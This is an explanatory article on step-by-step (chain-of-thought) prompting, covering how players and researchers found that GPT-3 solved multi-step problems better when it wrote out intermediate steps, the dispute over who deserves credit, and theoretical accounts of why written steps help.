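# Step-by-step prompting and the discovery of reasoning ability in language models after their release

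## Language models and multi-step problems before 2022

Large language models are computer programs that continue a piece of text, one small unit at a time. Step-by-step prompting means giving such a model a prompt that makes it write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. In 2022, two papers reported that language models solved many more multi-step problems when prompted this way, without being retrained. Many readers took this as the discovery of an ability the models already had. Whether they were right depends partly on how the models produce answers and how well they solved multi-step problems before anyone asked them for steps.

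### How a language model produces an answer

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens with a school arithmetic problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A person finds the final number of apples in two steps: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

A language model receives the question as a row of tokens. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary, often a whole word and sometimes a fragment of one. In GPT-3, the model that OpenAI presented in 2020, a token comes to about 0.7 of a word on average, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the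 product of these single predictions:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Each X is a token, and each factor is the probability of that token given all the tokens before it.

One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The numbers representing the text go through the network's layers in order (GPT-3 has 96), and the network outputs probabilities for the next token. A small program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, and this process repeats for every token of the answer. The network uses the same number of layers for each token, however hard the token is to predict, and each prediction depends on what the model has already written, including any mistakes.

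In direct answering, the model replies to the apples question with only the words "The answer is" and a number. It writes no intermediate steps, so it has to do both the subtraction and the addition inside the network.

The network's output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in its layers. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Developers first set the weights by pretraining. The network predicts the next token over a very large collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Pretraining does not treat arithmetic differently from other text; sums and their solutions are part of the collection. The result is a base model, which only continues text.

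Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights again. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning for a single task typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Developers also fine-tune models for broader aims, such as following instructions.

Prompting changes the text that the model continues but not the model's weights. In a zero-shot prompt, that text is the question, perhaps with an instruction or a lead-in such as "The answer is". A few-shot prompt puts solved examples, called exemplars, before the question. Wei and colleagues illustrate the ordinary few-shot method with a problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The exemplar gives the question and then only the result, 11. The cafeteria question follows in the same format, and in their illustration the model outputs 27.

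Brown and colleagues made few-shot prompting popular. They usually supplied between 10 and 100 exemplars, as many as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. They left open whether a model that does a task well after a few exemplars has learned it from them on the spot or recognised a pattern from its pretraining, a question that returns in later disputes. Their term for the method, "in-context learning", deliberately covers both possibilities.

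### The test problems

Most of the evidence on step-by-step prompting comes from a few test sets, each containing one type of problem. Five of them come up repeatedly.

| Test set | Sample problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies. If 16 people share them equally, how many does each person get? | 6 |
| MultiArith | A shop has 3 boxes of 8 pens and sells 10 pens. How many pens remain? | 14 |
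| Last-letter concatenation | Join the last letters of the words in "Lady Gaga". | ya |
| Coin flip | A coin is heads up. Maybelle flips it. Shalonda does not. Is it still heads up? | no |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Ann has a red ball, Ben a blue one, Cara a green one. Ann and Ben swap, then Ben and Cara swap. Which ball does Cara have? | red |

The MultiArith and shuffled-objects rows illustrate the form of the problems and are not actual test items. Every row requires at least one intermediate result that the question does not give: the 96 cookies, the 24 pens, the two separate letters, the number of flips, and the position of the balls after the first swap.

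GSM8K is the most important of the five. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. The writers avoided shared templates so that a model could not get far by matching a test problem to a near-copy in the training set. They also wrote out a full solution to each problem in ordinary language. After workers checked the problems by solving one another's, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% contained serious errors.

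The other sets are narrower. MultiArith, from 2015, contains shorter word problems that still need more than one calculation. The shuffled-objects task belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. The last-letter and coin-flip tasks are artificial puzzles. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, credit them to Wei and colleagues and make them a little longer, with four names to take letters from and four people who may or may not flip the coin. Both puzzles come from the 2022 literature, so researchers' opinion in 2021 was based on other tests.

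### What researchers believed by late 2021

The scores below are of historical interest. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran a set of altered grade-school word problems on Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models in March 2026, and it treats such problems as saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart.

In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic question, with 2,000 random instances of each, and counted only exact answers as correct. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. But it scored only 29.2% on two-digit multiplication, such as 24 × 42, and 21.3% on calculations with three single digits, such as 6 + (4 × 8).

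Both 6 + (4 × 8) and the long multiplication example involve intermediate results, although most people would find the first much easier. The first has 32, and the second has its partial products. The test format required a number immediately after the question, which left the model nowhere to write these results.

Brown and colleagues described these results as "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic" and pointed to the effect of model size. Their second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and every other kind of question less than 10% of the time. They also looked for signs of memorisation and found few. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in the training text, and many of GPT-3's wrong answers looked like real calculations with a slip, such as failing to carry a 1. On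 this evidence, a larger model might well have done better.

Rae and colleagues at DeepMind trained six language models, ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, on the same data and for the same number of tokens. Differences in their results were therefore due to size and the computation that goes with it. Gopher beat the best of the smaller models by more than 25% in relative terms on 79 of 152 tasks, and showed no gain on 16. The gains were largest in medicine, science and the humanities, and smallest in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. On some tests, including high-school mathematics, Gopher scored below a smaller model. For certain kinds of mathematical and logical task, Rae and colleagues thought it "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

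Researchers usually plot accuracy against model size, and they call the scaling curve flat when larger models do little or no better than small ones. In the Gopher family, the curve was flat for high-school mathematics but not for reading comprehension. On a reading exam for high-school pupils, accuracy rose from 30.6% at 7.1 billion parameters to 71.6% at 280 billion. Kojima and colleagues describe the last-letter and coin-flip puzzles, which are easy for people, as typical cases of a flat curve. Citing Gopher, Wei and colleagues make the broader claim that ordinary few-shot prompting works poorly on reasoning tasks and often improves little with model size.

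A flat curve in mathematics doesn't rule out improvement at sizes that nobody has tried. On the reading exam, the smaller Gopher models also made almost no progress (27.2% at 417 million parameters, 30.6% at 7.1 billion) before the large jump. The curve also covers only one way of asking the questions. Apart from the tests of plain text prediction, Rae and colleagues used multiple choice throughout. They had the model assign a probability to each answer on offer and counted the most probable one as its choice, so the model wrote nothing. The Gopher results are good evidence that size did little to improve direct answering in mathematics, but they don't show how the same models would have done if they had written out intermediate steps.

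Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the GSM8K training problems and their written solutions, so that a model would write out a full solution before giving the final number. Because the models often made mistakes in simple arithmetic, the researchers added a calculator. The training solutions contained marks around each calculation, and when a model produced such a mark during testing, a program filled in the correct result.

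The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved only 33% of the test problems, according to figures that Kojima and colleagues later listed for comparison. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but the gains were so slow that simple extrapolation suggested size alone was unlikely to produce a high score. Cobbe and colleagues blamed token-by-token generation. A model that writes this way has no mechanism for going back to correct an error, and one wrong line usually spoils everything after it.

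Their remedy was a verifier, a second language model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. To train it, they had the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final number alone. A few labels were misleading because some solutions reach the right number through bad reasoning. In the test, the fine-tuned model again wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and they took the one the verifier rated highest as the answer. This raised the largest GPT-3's score to 55%. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues equate with making the model 30 times larger.

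In its October 2021 announcement, OpenAI still called the AI of the day "quite weak at commonsense multistep reasoning". A small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a selection of the problems, and the system with the verifier scored 55% on the same selection. That result required one of the largest models in existence, 7,500 worked solutions, a calculator, a second model to score the answers, and a hundred attempts at every question. These requirements gave observers in late 2021 reason to think that developers would have to train multi-step arithmetic into a model at some expense.

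In the same paper, Cobbe and colleagues also fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model to give the final number directly, without writing any steps first. Its score on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%, so most of its performance depended on the written steps. But the model had learned to write those steps from thousands of human solutions, and the comparison did not show how a model without such training would perform if a prompt alone led it to write steps.

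## When the effect was found, and in which models

The two papers of 2022 used different prompts. Wei and colleagues, who published in January, put a few exemplars before the question and wrote out the steps of each solution, and these worked examples led the model to write steps of its own. Kojima and colleagues, who followed in May, needed no exemplars. They started the model's answer with a trigger phrase, "Let's think step by step", and let it continue. Outside users had been working with GPT-3 since the summer of 2020, and some had already seen that writing out steps could turn its wrong answers into right ones. The two papers also tested several models, some new and some private to Google. The claim that people discovered an ability in a model already in use may therefore be true of only some of these models.

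### What counts as discovery after release

A behaviour is discovered after release if people outside the company are already using the model, its makers neither designed nor predicted the behaviour, and someone then shows it without changing the weights the model was released with.

These requirements rule out other explanations for a better score. If the developer is still training the model, the further training may have improved it. If the developer planned the behaviour, it is a feature, even if users find it late. If researchers fine-tune the model before testing it, they may have taught it the behaviour they report.

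The hardest part to establish is that a developer did not predict the effect, because developers may know about a behaviour and not disclose it. The evidence is therefore indirect: which tests the developer's researchers ran, which they left out, and what they did in their next project.

### Earlier work on written solutions

Researchers had trained models to write out solutions for years before anyone prompted GPT-3 to do so. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Wang Ling and colleagues trained a program to solve algebra word problems and explain the working. Kojima and colleagues later used these problems, known as AQUA-RAT, as one of their test sets. In 2019, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to explain its answers to commonsense questions. Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K models of 2021 were also trained to write out solutions.

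Maxwell Nye and colleagues came closest to the later result. In *Show Your Work* (2021), they trained models to write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad", text that comes before the final answer. They also tried putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, but this worked less well on their tasks, as Kojima and colleagues note.

A good score in these projects may reflect what the model learned from the solutions. The projects do show that the value of written steps was known by 2022, but most researchers did not yet realize that a large model would write useful steps without being trained on solutions.

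In an early project from 2020, Vered Shwartz and colleagues used GPT-2 and similar models to answer commonsense questions without changing the models' weights. They had the models answer smaller questions first, such as what a word means. They needed no exemplars, but they had to design the smaller questions by hand for each task.

### From AI Dungeon to the papers of 2022

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020. The company then opened an API, which let outside programs send text to the model and receive its continuation. Jim the AI Whisperer, a Substack writer who worked with early GPT-3 products, dates the opening to June 2020. Other people used the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. The free version used GPT-2, and a paid version called Dragon used GPT-3.

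Players and early API users found the effect in July 2020. According to Gwern Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), GPT-3 failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, when a user asked for the answer outright, but it could solve them when the user set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Brown and colleagues' test, which left no room for working, had shown the same weakness in arithmetic. In the dialogue, the character's explanation includes the partial products, and the model can use them when it writes the total.

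Some of the original evidence survives in Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a long list of links. It includes a thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in which players talk to Holo, a wolf character from a Japanese novel series. Another thread uses a scenario based on the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo* for arithmetic. Two posts by a user called kleptid are dated 17 July 2020. The same year, a user called blixt recommended having GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

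These reports are anecdotes. They don't record how often the trick failed, and AI Dungeon let players ask for a new continuation whenever they disliked the last one.

Zachary Robertson soon gave a fuller account on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). He wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. After a long exchange in which the model suggested methods, some of them wrong, he divided the job between two sessions. One session took the first number off the list and returned the rest. The other added that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct, although Robertson twice had to ask again when the model didn't give an answer. The model was less reliable with larger numbers, and in one trial it gave the sum of 115 and 23 as 1241.

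Robertson did a good part of this work himself. He chose the steps and carried each result from one session to the other, whereas in a chain of thought the model writes all the steps. One commenter worried that people would be most impressed by demonstrations in which the human's contribution was hardest to see. Others tried AI Dungeon and got nothing comparable. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and claimed only that his was the first implementation he knew of. In his slides for a talk later that year, *GPT3* (2020), the method has one line in a list of prompting techniques, under the name "Chaining", which he explains as breaking questions up.

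Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell brought the idea into a research paper in February 2021. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, they used the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on a simple arithmetic problem. Kojima and colleagues, whose paper 15 months later made the method famous, acknowledge this as a forerunner of their own phrase, but point out that Reynolds and McDonell treated it as an example for one task and did not measure its effect. When Kojima and colleagues tested the earlier sentence on a later version of GPT-3, the model scored 72.2% on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% with "Let's think step by step".

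In 2022, two groups ran step-by-step prompts on whole test sets and compared the results with direct answering. The reports from 2020 lacked this comparison, so a sceptical reader could not tell a real effect from a few lucky outputs.

In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* (2024), Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and Wei and colleagues' paper, and treats the delay as a warning about testing models before release. The papers were exactly 20 months apart, from 28 May 2020 to 28 January 2022. His figure is closer to the time between the API's opening and Wei and colleagues' paper, which appeared 18 months after the players' posts.

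Some popular accounts give dates that are much less accurate. Kira Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* dates the players' discovery to 2022 and the Google researchers' publication to January 2024, both two years too late.

### The original GPT-3

The largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, best fits the definition. Its results are easy to miss because Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiments on a later version and put the detailed figures for the original in an appendix.

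The model answered the 600 problems of MultiArith with four kinds of prompt. It got 3.3% right when it answered directly with no exemplars, and adding the trigger phrase raised this to 19.0%. It scored 8.1% with eight ordinary exemplars and 44.3% when the same exemplars included worked steps.

Chance can't explain differences of this size on 600 problems. The software always picked the most likely next token, so random sampling didn't cause them either. A limit of 128 tokens per output may have cut some solutions short, in which case the scores for written steps are slightly too low.

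Step-by-step prompting greatly improved the scores of the original 2020 GPT-3, but from a very low starting point. Even with worked examples, the model got more than half of these school problems wrong, and with the phrase alone it got four in five wrong. The much higher figures in some accounts of the discovery come from later models.

Kojima and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2022, nearly two years after the model's release. They used the model that OpenAI's API offered as "davinci", and inferred its size from an OpenAI index and a blog post by EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. The API did not expose the model's weights, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had altered it since 2020. However, the players' reports describe the same behaviour in July 2020, within weeks of the API's opening. Those reports contain no measurements, but together with the 2022 tests they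 are fairly good evidence that the original model already had this ability.

The original model also could not have picked up the trick from its users. OpenAI finished training it before outsiders had access, so its training text can't contain their prompts or forum posts. That text did contain ordinary worked solutions, as any large collection of web text does.

Branwen says outright that nobody foresaw the effect, and the public evidence supports this. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's arithmetic only by direct answering. OpenAI's next major attempt at word problems, by Cobbe and colleagues in October 2021, relied on fine-tuning to produce written steps. If OpenAI had planned for GPT-3 to solve such problems from a prompt, it would probably have tested that first. Private conversations at the company could still show otherwise, but nobody has published any that do.

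### Later versions of GPT-3

OpenAI later fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions and called them InstructGPT. Kojima and colleagues tested two large ones, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. The second, released in 2022, produced their paper's best-known result, a rise from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith when they added the trigger phrase.

On text-davinci-001, the older of the two, the trigger phrase raised accuracy from 8.0% to 47.8%, more than double what the phrase achieved with the original GPT-3. Eight worked examples gave only 36.8% on this model, although they outperformed the phrase on both the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Training to follow instructions may have made text-davinci-001 respond better to a bare request for steps. If so, part of the gain that readers credit to the phrase depends on training that OpenAI did after 2020.

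The contents of that training are uncertain. Kojima and colleagues write that the two versions differ in their fine-tuning data, which OpenAI collected from its API up to October 2019 for text-davinci-001 and up to June 2021 for text-davinci-002. The earlier date can't be right for API data if the API opened in June 2020, and more likely refers to pretraining text. In that case, either version could have learned from prompts that users wrote after July 2020, when step-by-step prompting was already circulating among them. Outsiders could not check this, and there is no direct evidence that it happened.

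Kojima and colleagues list the lack of public information about training data as a limitation, and they offer two replies. They found large gains in every recent large model they tried, and on problems outside arithmetic, which makes it unlikely that the models were repeating memorised answers. They also read Long Ouyang and colleagues' (2022) description of the InstructGPT data and concluded that OpenAI had not specially engineered the data for multi-step reasoning.

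The second reply weakens the suspicion that OpenAI had built a dataset to teach reasoning, but it does less to rule out the possibility that the training data happened to include worked solutions. Ouyang and colleagues also described InstructGPT in general, and OpenAI did not disclose exactly how it trained text-davinci-002. By the time OpenAI released that model, its researchers had shown in their work on GSM8K that a fine-tuned GPT-3 did far better when it wrote out its steps, so someone at the company probably expected written steps to help.

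### Google's models and the open ones

Wei and colleagues also used two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, which Google had not opened to the public when the two papers came out. Kojima and colleagues could test PaLM because some of them had ties to Google, and they thank Jason Wei and Denny Zhou, who co-wrote the earlier paper, for help in running it.

PaLM's developers also knew about the effect from the start. Google presented the model in April 2022, three months after the first version of Wei and colleagues' paper, and the paper introducing PaLM already included tests with step-by-step exemplars. The PaLM results are still good evidence that a prompt can bring out the effect without changing the weights, but they don't show that anyone was surprised by a model already in use.

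Kojima and colleagues also tried the trigger phrase on five models that anyone could download, so there is no doubt that their weights were fixed: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, T0 and a 13-billion-parameter version of OPT. None scored above 3.2% on MultiArith with the phrase, and four of the five did slightly worse than when answering directly. All five were far smaller than the largest GPT-3. The three smaller versions of the original GPT-3 also gained almost nothing.

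| Model | Access in early 2022 | Fit with discovery after release |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | OpenAI's API, since 2020 | Good; outsiders could not inspect the weights |
| Text-davinci-001 | OpenAI's API | Partial; later fine-tuning may have contributed |
| Text-davinci-002 | OpenAI's API, new in 2022 | Weak; undisclosed training, and OpenAI already knew that written steps helped |
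| LaMDA | Inside Google | None; not released |
| PaLM | Inside Google | None; not released, and its makers tested the method before presenting it |
| GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, T0, OPT (13 billion) | Free to download | None; the phrase brought no real gain |

The claim that reasoning ability was discovered after release therefore depends mainly on one model. Few people could use that model in 2020, and only OpenAI had its weights.

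### The dispute over credit

In April 2026 Alex Reisner told the players' story in *The Atlantic*, in an article Branwen lists as *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. According to Lara Translate's summary, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Reisner says the players were among the first people to see a chain of thought at work. He also tracked down Robertson, by then a doctoral student at Stanford, who seemed to remember little about it and had no interest in fame.

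Branwen also credits the players, and writes that EleutherAI and then several academic groups "rediscovered" the method. The word implies that the players found it first, but leaves open whether the later groups had heard of them.

Sceptics doubt that the laboratories had overlooked step-by-step prompting, or that it mattered if they had. They argue that any researcher would try asking a model to show its working on a maths problem, and that people inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times. In their view, the method became popular in 2022 because models had by then grown capable enough to benefit from it.

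Players and early API users were probably the first to see the effect in GPT-3. They posted about it in July 2020, seven months before Reynolds and McDonell's paper and 18 months before Wei and colleagues'. Saying they invented the technique would be too strong, though, because Ling and colleagues had trained a program to explain its working three years before those posts.

Influence is harder to trace. Kojima and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell but none of the forum posts, and the idea could have come from the research on written solutions rather than from a game. The sceptics are less convincing when they call the method obvious, because OpenAI's researchers had access to GPT-3 in 2021 and still collected thousands of written solutions to train it on. Wei and colleagues then showed that eight worked examples were enough but, as Kojima and colleagues observe, did not report how the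 models performed without any.

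## Why writing out steps improves answers, and why model size mattered

A chain of thought gives the model no new facts, because everything in it comes from the question and the weights, which the model also has when it answers directly. Researchers have offered two main explanations for why written steps still help. One is that a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to answer. The other is that its training text rarely puts all the facts needed for an answer in the same place.

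### Fixed depth and written results

When each step of a calculation depends on the previous result, the number of layers in the network limits how many steps it can complete in one forward pass. GPT-3's 96 layers allow many steps, but a longer question only adds tokens to process in parallel, without adding layers.

Writing out a result avoids this limit. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3" in its answer to the apples problem, the 3 is part of the text, and the next forward pass takes it as input at the bottom layer along with the question. All the layers are then available for the addition. A model that writes 50 tokens before its answer has 50 passes that can build on one another.

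The network also keeps its internal numbers for earlier tokens, and later passes can use them. But He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that each layer can draw only on the layer below. A result the network computes at layer 60 is available only from layer 61 upwards, unless the model writes it down and so feeds it back in at layer 1. *NN Inner Monologue* describes the written output as a substitute for the working memory these networks lack.

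### What the theorems prove

Theorists have made this argument precise for transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and the other large models of 2022, by comparing a forward pass to a circuit of simple gates. Each gate takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output.

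TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve when the circuit's depth stays the same however long the input becomes, and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length, such as n² or n³. These problems can be solved in a fixed number of rounds, with a huge amount of work done simultaneously in each round.

TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding up long lists of them. A network of fixed depth could therefore, in principle, multiply two-digit numbers in one pass, so GPT-3's poor score on that task doesn't reflect a fundamental limit of transformers.

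Earlier work had shown that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ when they answer directly. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what more transformers can solve by writing out steps, which depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
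| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. The coin-flip puzzle has two states, heads and tails. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so on their account a short chain gains little on a long problem. A number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length is enough to decide whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Researchers believe a transformer can't do this when it answers directly.

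Their general result places a transformer with t(n) written steps between two limits on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. The left side means that a transformer can reproduce t(n) steps of a Turing machine by writing t(n) tokens. The right side means that a Turing machine can solve any problem in CoT(t(n)) with memory proportional to t(n) + log n.

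These results assume that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows at most logarithmically with the text's length. The left side also requires an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a layer draws on information at earlier tokens. This form gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest, and it can't select the current token. The construction also needs a slightly more general version of the usual step for rescaling internal numbers. The limits on direct answering require less, but they depend on the unproved belief that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes of problem.

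Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion for networks whose internal numbers have a fixed precision, as they do on real hardware. When it answers directly, such a network can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. For long enough inputs, it can't tell whether a count is odd or even, as the coin-flip puzzle requires. If it writes out T steps, however, a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit with T gates.

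Their proof illustrates how the steps work. The model writes the value of one gate per token, and each gate comes after the gates whose results it needs. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, 0 and 1. Its first gate reverses the first input, and its second gate applies AND to the second input and the first gate's result. For the first gate, the model reverses 0 and writes 1. For the second gate, attention fetches the second input and the 1 that the model just wrote, a later part of the layer combines them, and the model writes 1 again. A circuit with a thousand gates in a row would need a thousand tokens but no extra layers.

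Both papers describe what a network could do with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting. Li and colleagues even allow a different network for each input length. The limits on direct answering concern inputs that grow without bound. GSM8K problems have at most eight steps, and no theorem rules out a 96-layer network doing eight steps of school arithmetic in one pass.

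### Tracking shuffled objects

The shuffled-objects task shows where the theorems do and don't apply to the 2022 tests. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cara, the obvious method is to follow the swaps one at a time, but with three people there is also a shortcut.

Ann, Ben and Cara can be numbered 0, 1 and 2, counting in a circle so that 0 comes after 2. When people i and j swap, a ball held by person x goes to person i + j − x. The red ball starts with Ann. She swaps with Ben, and 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so Ben has it. Ben then swaps with Cara, and 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so Cara ends up with it. The rule also works when the person holding the ball isn't part of the swap. If Ben and Cara swap while Ann holds the ball, 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, which is 0 on the circle, so Ann keeps it.

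For a long game, let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the sums i + j for each swap, and let x₀ be the person who has the ball at the start. Its final holder is

sₙ − sₙ₋₁ + sₙ₋₂ − … ± x₀

counted round the circle. No term in this sum depends on any other, so a circuit can add them all up at once. Tracking three objects is therefore in TC⁰, however many swaps there are.

Nobody knows of such a shortcut for five objects, and most researchers believe that none exists. The 120 possible rearrangements of five objects form the permutation group S₅. Its word problem is to determine whether a list of these rearrangements, carried out in order, puts everything back where it started. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which researchers widely believe is larger than TC⁰. Any rearrangement of five objects can be made with at most four swaps, so the word problem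 can be restated as a game with five balls. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer can play long games with five balls by answering directly. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can play them if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

Kojima and colleagues used the version with three objects, and the trigger phrase raised scores there too. The theorems alone can't explain that gain, since a transformer could in principle have used the alternating sum. But a language model is unlikely to have learned that method, because people who write about swaps describe them one after another.

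Small networks trained on these problems behave much as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions. With a chain, even networks with few layers did well. Because a chain also gives a network more to learn from, they tested a control network that received the intermediate results as extra training targets but couldn't write them out before answering. The control failed with five objects. It worked on moderately long lists in a task inside TC⁰, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, although networks with a chain still did better on long lists.

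He and colleagues varied the number of layers, using a subgroup of S₅ with 60 members. If the usual belief about TC⁰ holds, direct answering on long lists from this group can do no better than chance. Four-layer transformers that wrote out each intermediate result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased the chain before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained to answer directly succeeded on short lists and failed on long ones. The length at which they failed grew with the number of layers, which is strong evidence for the depth account on this kind of problem.

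### Connecting facts that appear apart

Many questions need only two or three steps, so a large network should have enough layers for them. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers an explanation based on training text rather than depth. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate. Pages about countries usually don't describe the weather in their capitals, so text like this rarely connects France directly with the climate of Paris. If a model trained on it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can continue with a connection that is common in its training text.

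In terms of probability, the model needs to know how likely C is, given A. If A affects C only through B, it can get there by adding up over the possible values of B:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Suppose that B is 90% likely when A is true, and that C is 80% likely with B and 10% likely without it. Then P(C | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model can learn all the probabilities in this sum from texts that never mention A and C together.

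Prystawski and colleagues prove that this route is more accurate under simple conditions. They consider a chain of variables, each depending on the one before, and a model trained only on neighbouring pairs. They also assume that training pulls all the model's estimates somewhat towards uniform probabilities. For two variables that never appeared together in training, the model's best direct estimate makes all values equally likely. Going through the variables in between gives a mixture of the true probability and this uniform estimate, which is always closer to the true probability. They call the difference in accuracy the reasoning gap.

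They then tested the idea on transformers trained on artificial data. They built networks of 100 variables, each with the value 0 or 1 and each influencing some of the others, and generated a million training samples from each network. Each sample listed only some of the variables. In the main condition, these were close neighbours, and the researchers kept 25 pairs of distant but strongly related variables out of training. The trained model then had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other, either immediately or after writing out values for variables in between.

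Writing out the intermediate variables made the estimates more accurate, but only if the training samples had been local. Accuracy was about the same whether the model chose these variables itself or the researchers supplied the ideal ones. When models answered immediately, they tended to give the overall frequency of the second variable, as though the two variables were unrelated. Training on local samples and then writing out the steps also required much less data than training on samples that showed every variable at once.

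The experiment used small models and data with no natural language, so it shows that local training data can produce the effect, but not how much of GPT-3's gain came from it. The idea extends easily to school arithmetic. The web has many lines such as "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9", while a problem that starts with 23 apples, takes away 20 and adds 6 may not appear anywhere. This explanation is compatible with the one about depth, which matters most in long problems where every step depends on the last. Local training data matters even when there are only two steps.

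### Equations, dots and late explanations

Wei and colleagues tried to find out which part of a chain of thought improves answers. They changed the examples in the prompt in three ways and tested the new prompts on LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and PaLM with 540 billion.

In one version, the exemplars contained only an equation before the answer. This helped little on GSM8K, but it did help on sets of problems with one or two steps, where the equation follows easily from the question. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn directly into an equation, and that sentences let the model deal with one part at a time.

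The paper's own example only partly supports this conclusion. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20, and the model must find his total. When LaMDA gave only an equation, it wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. This multiplies minutes by a percentage, so the model did misread the question. But it also made an arithmetic error, since the left side equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When it used full sentences, it wrote that 4 × 1.25 = 5 and that the total was 9.

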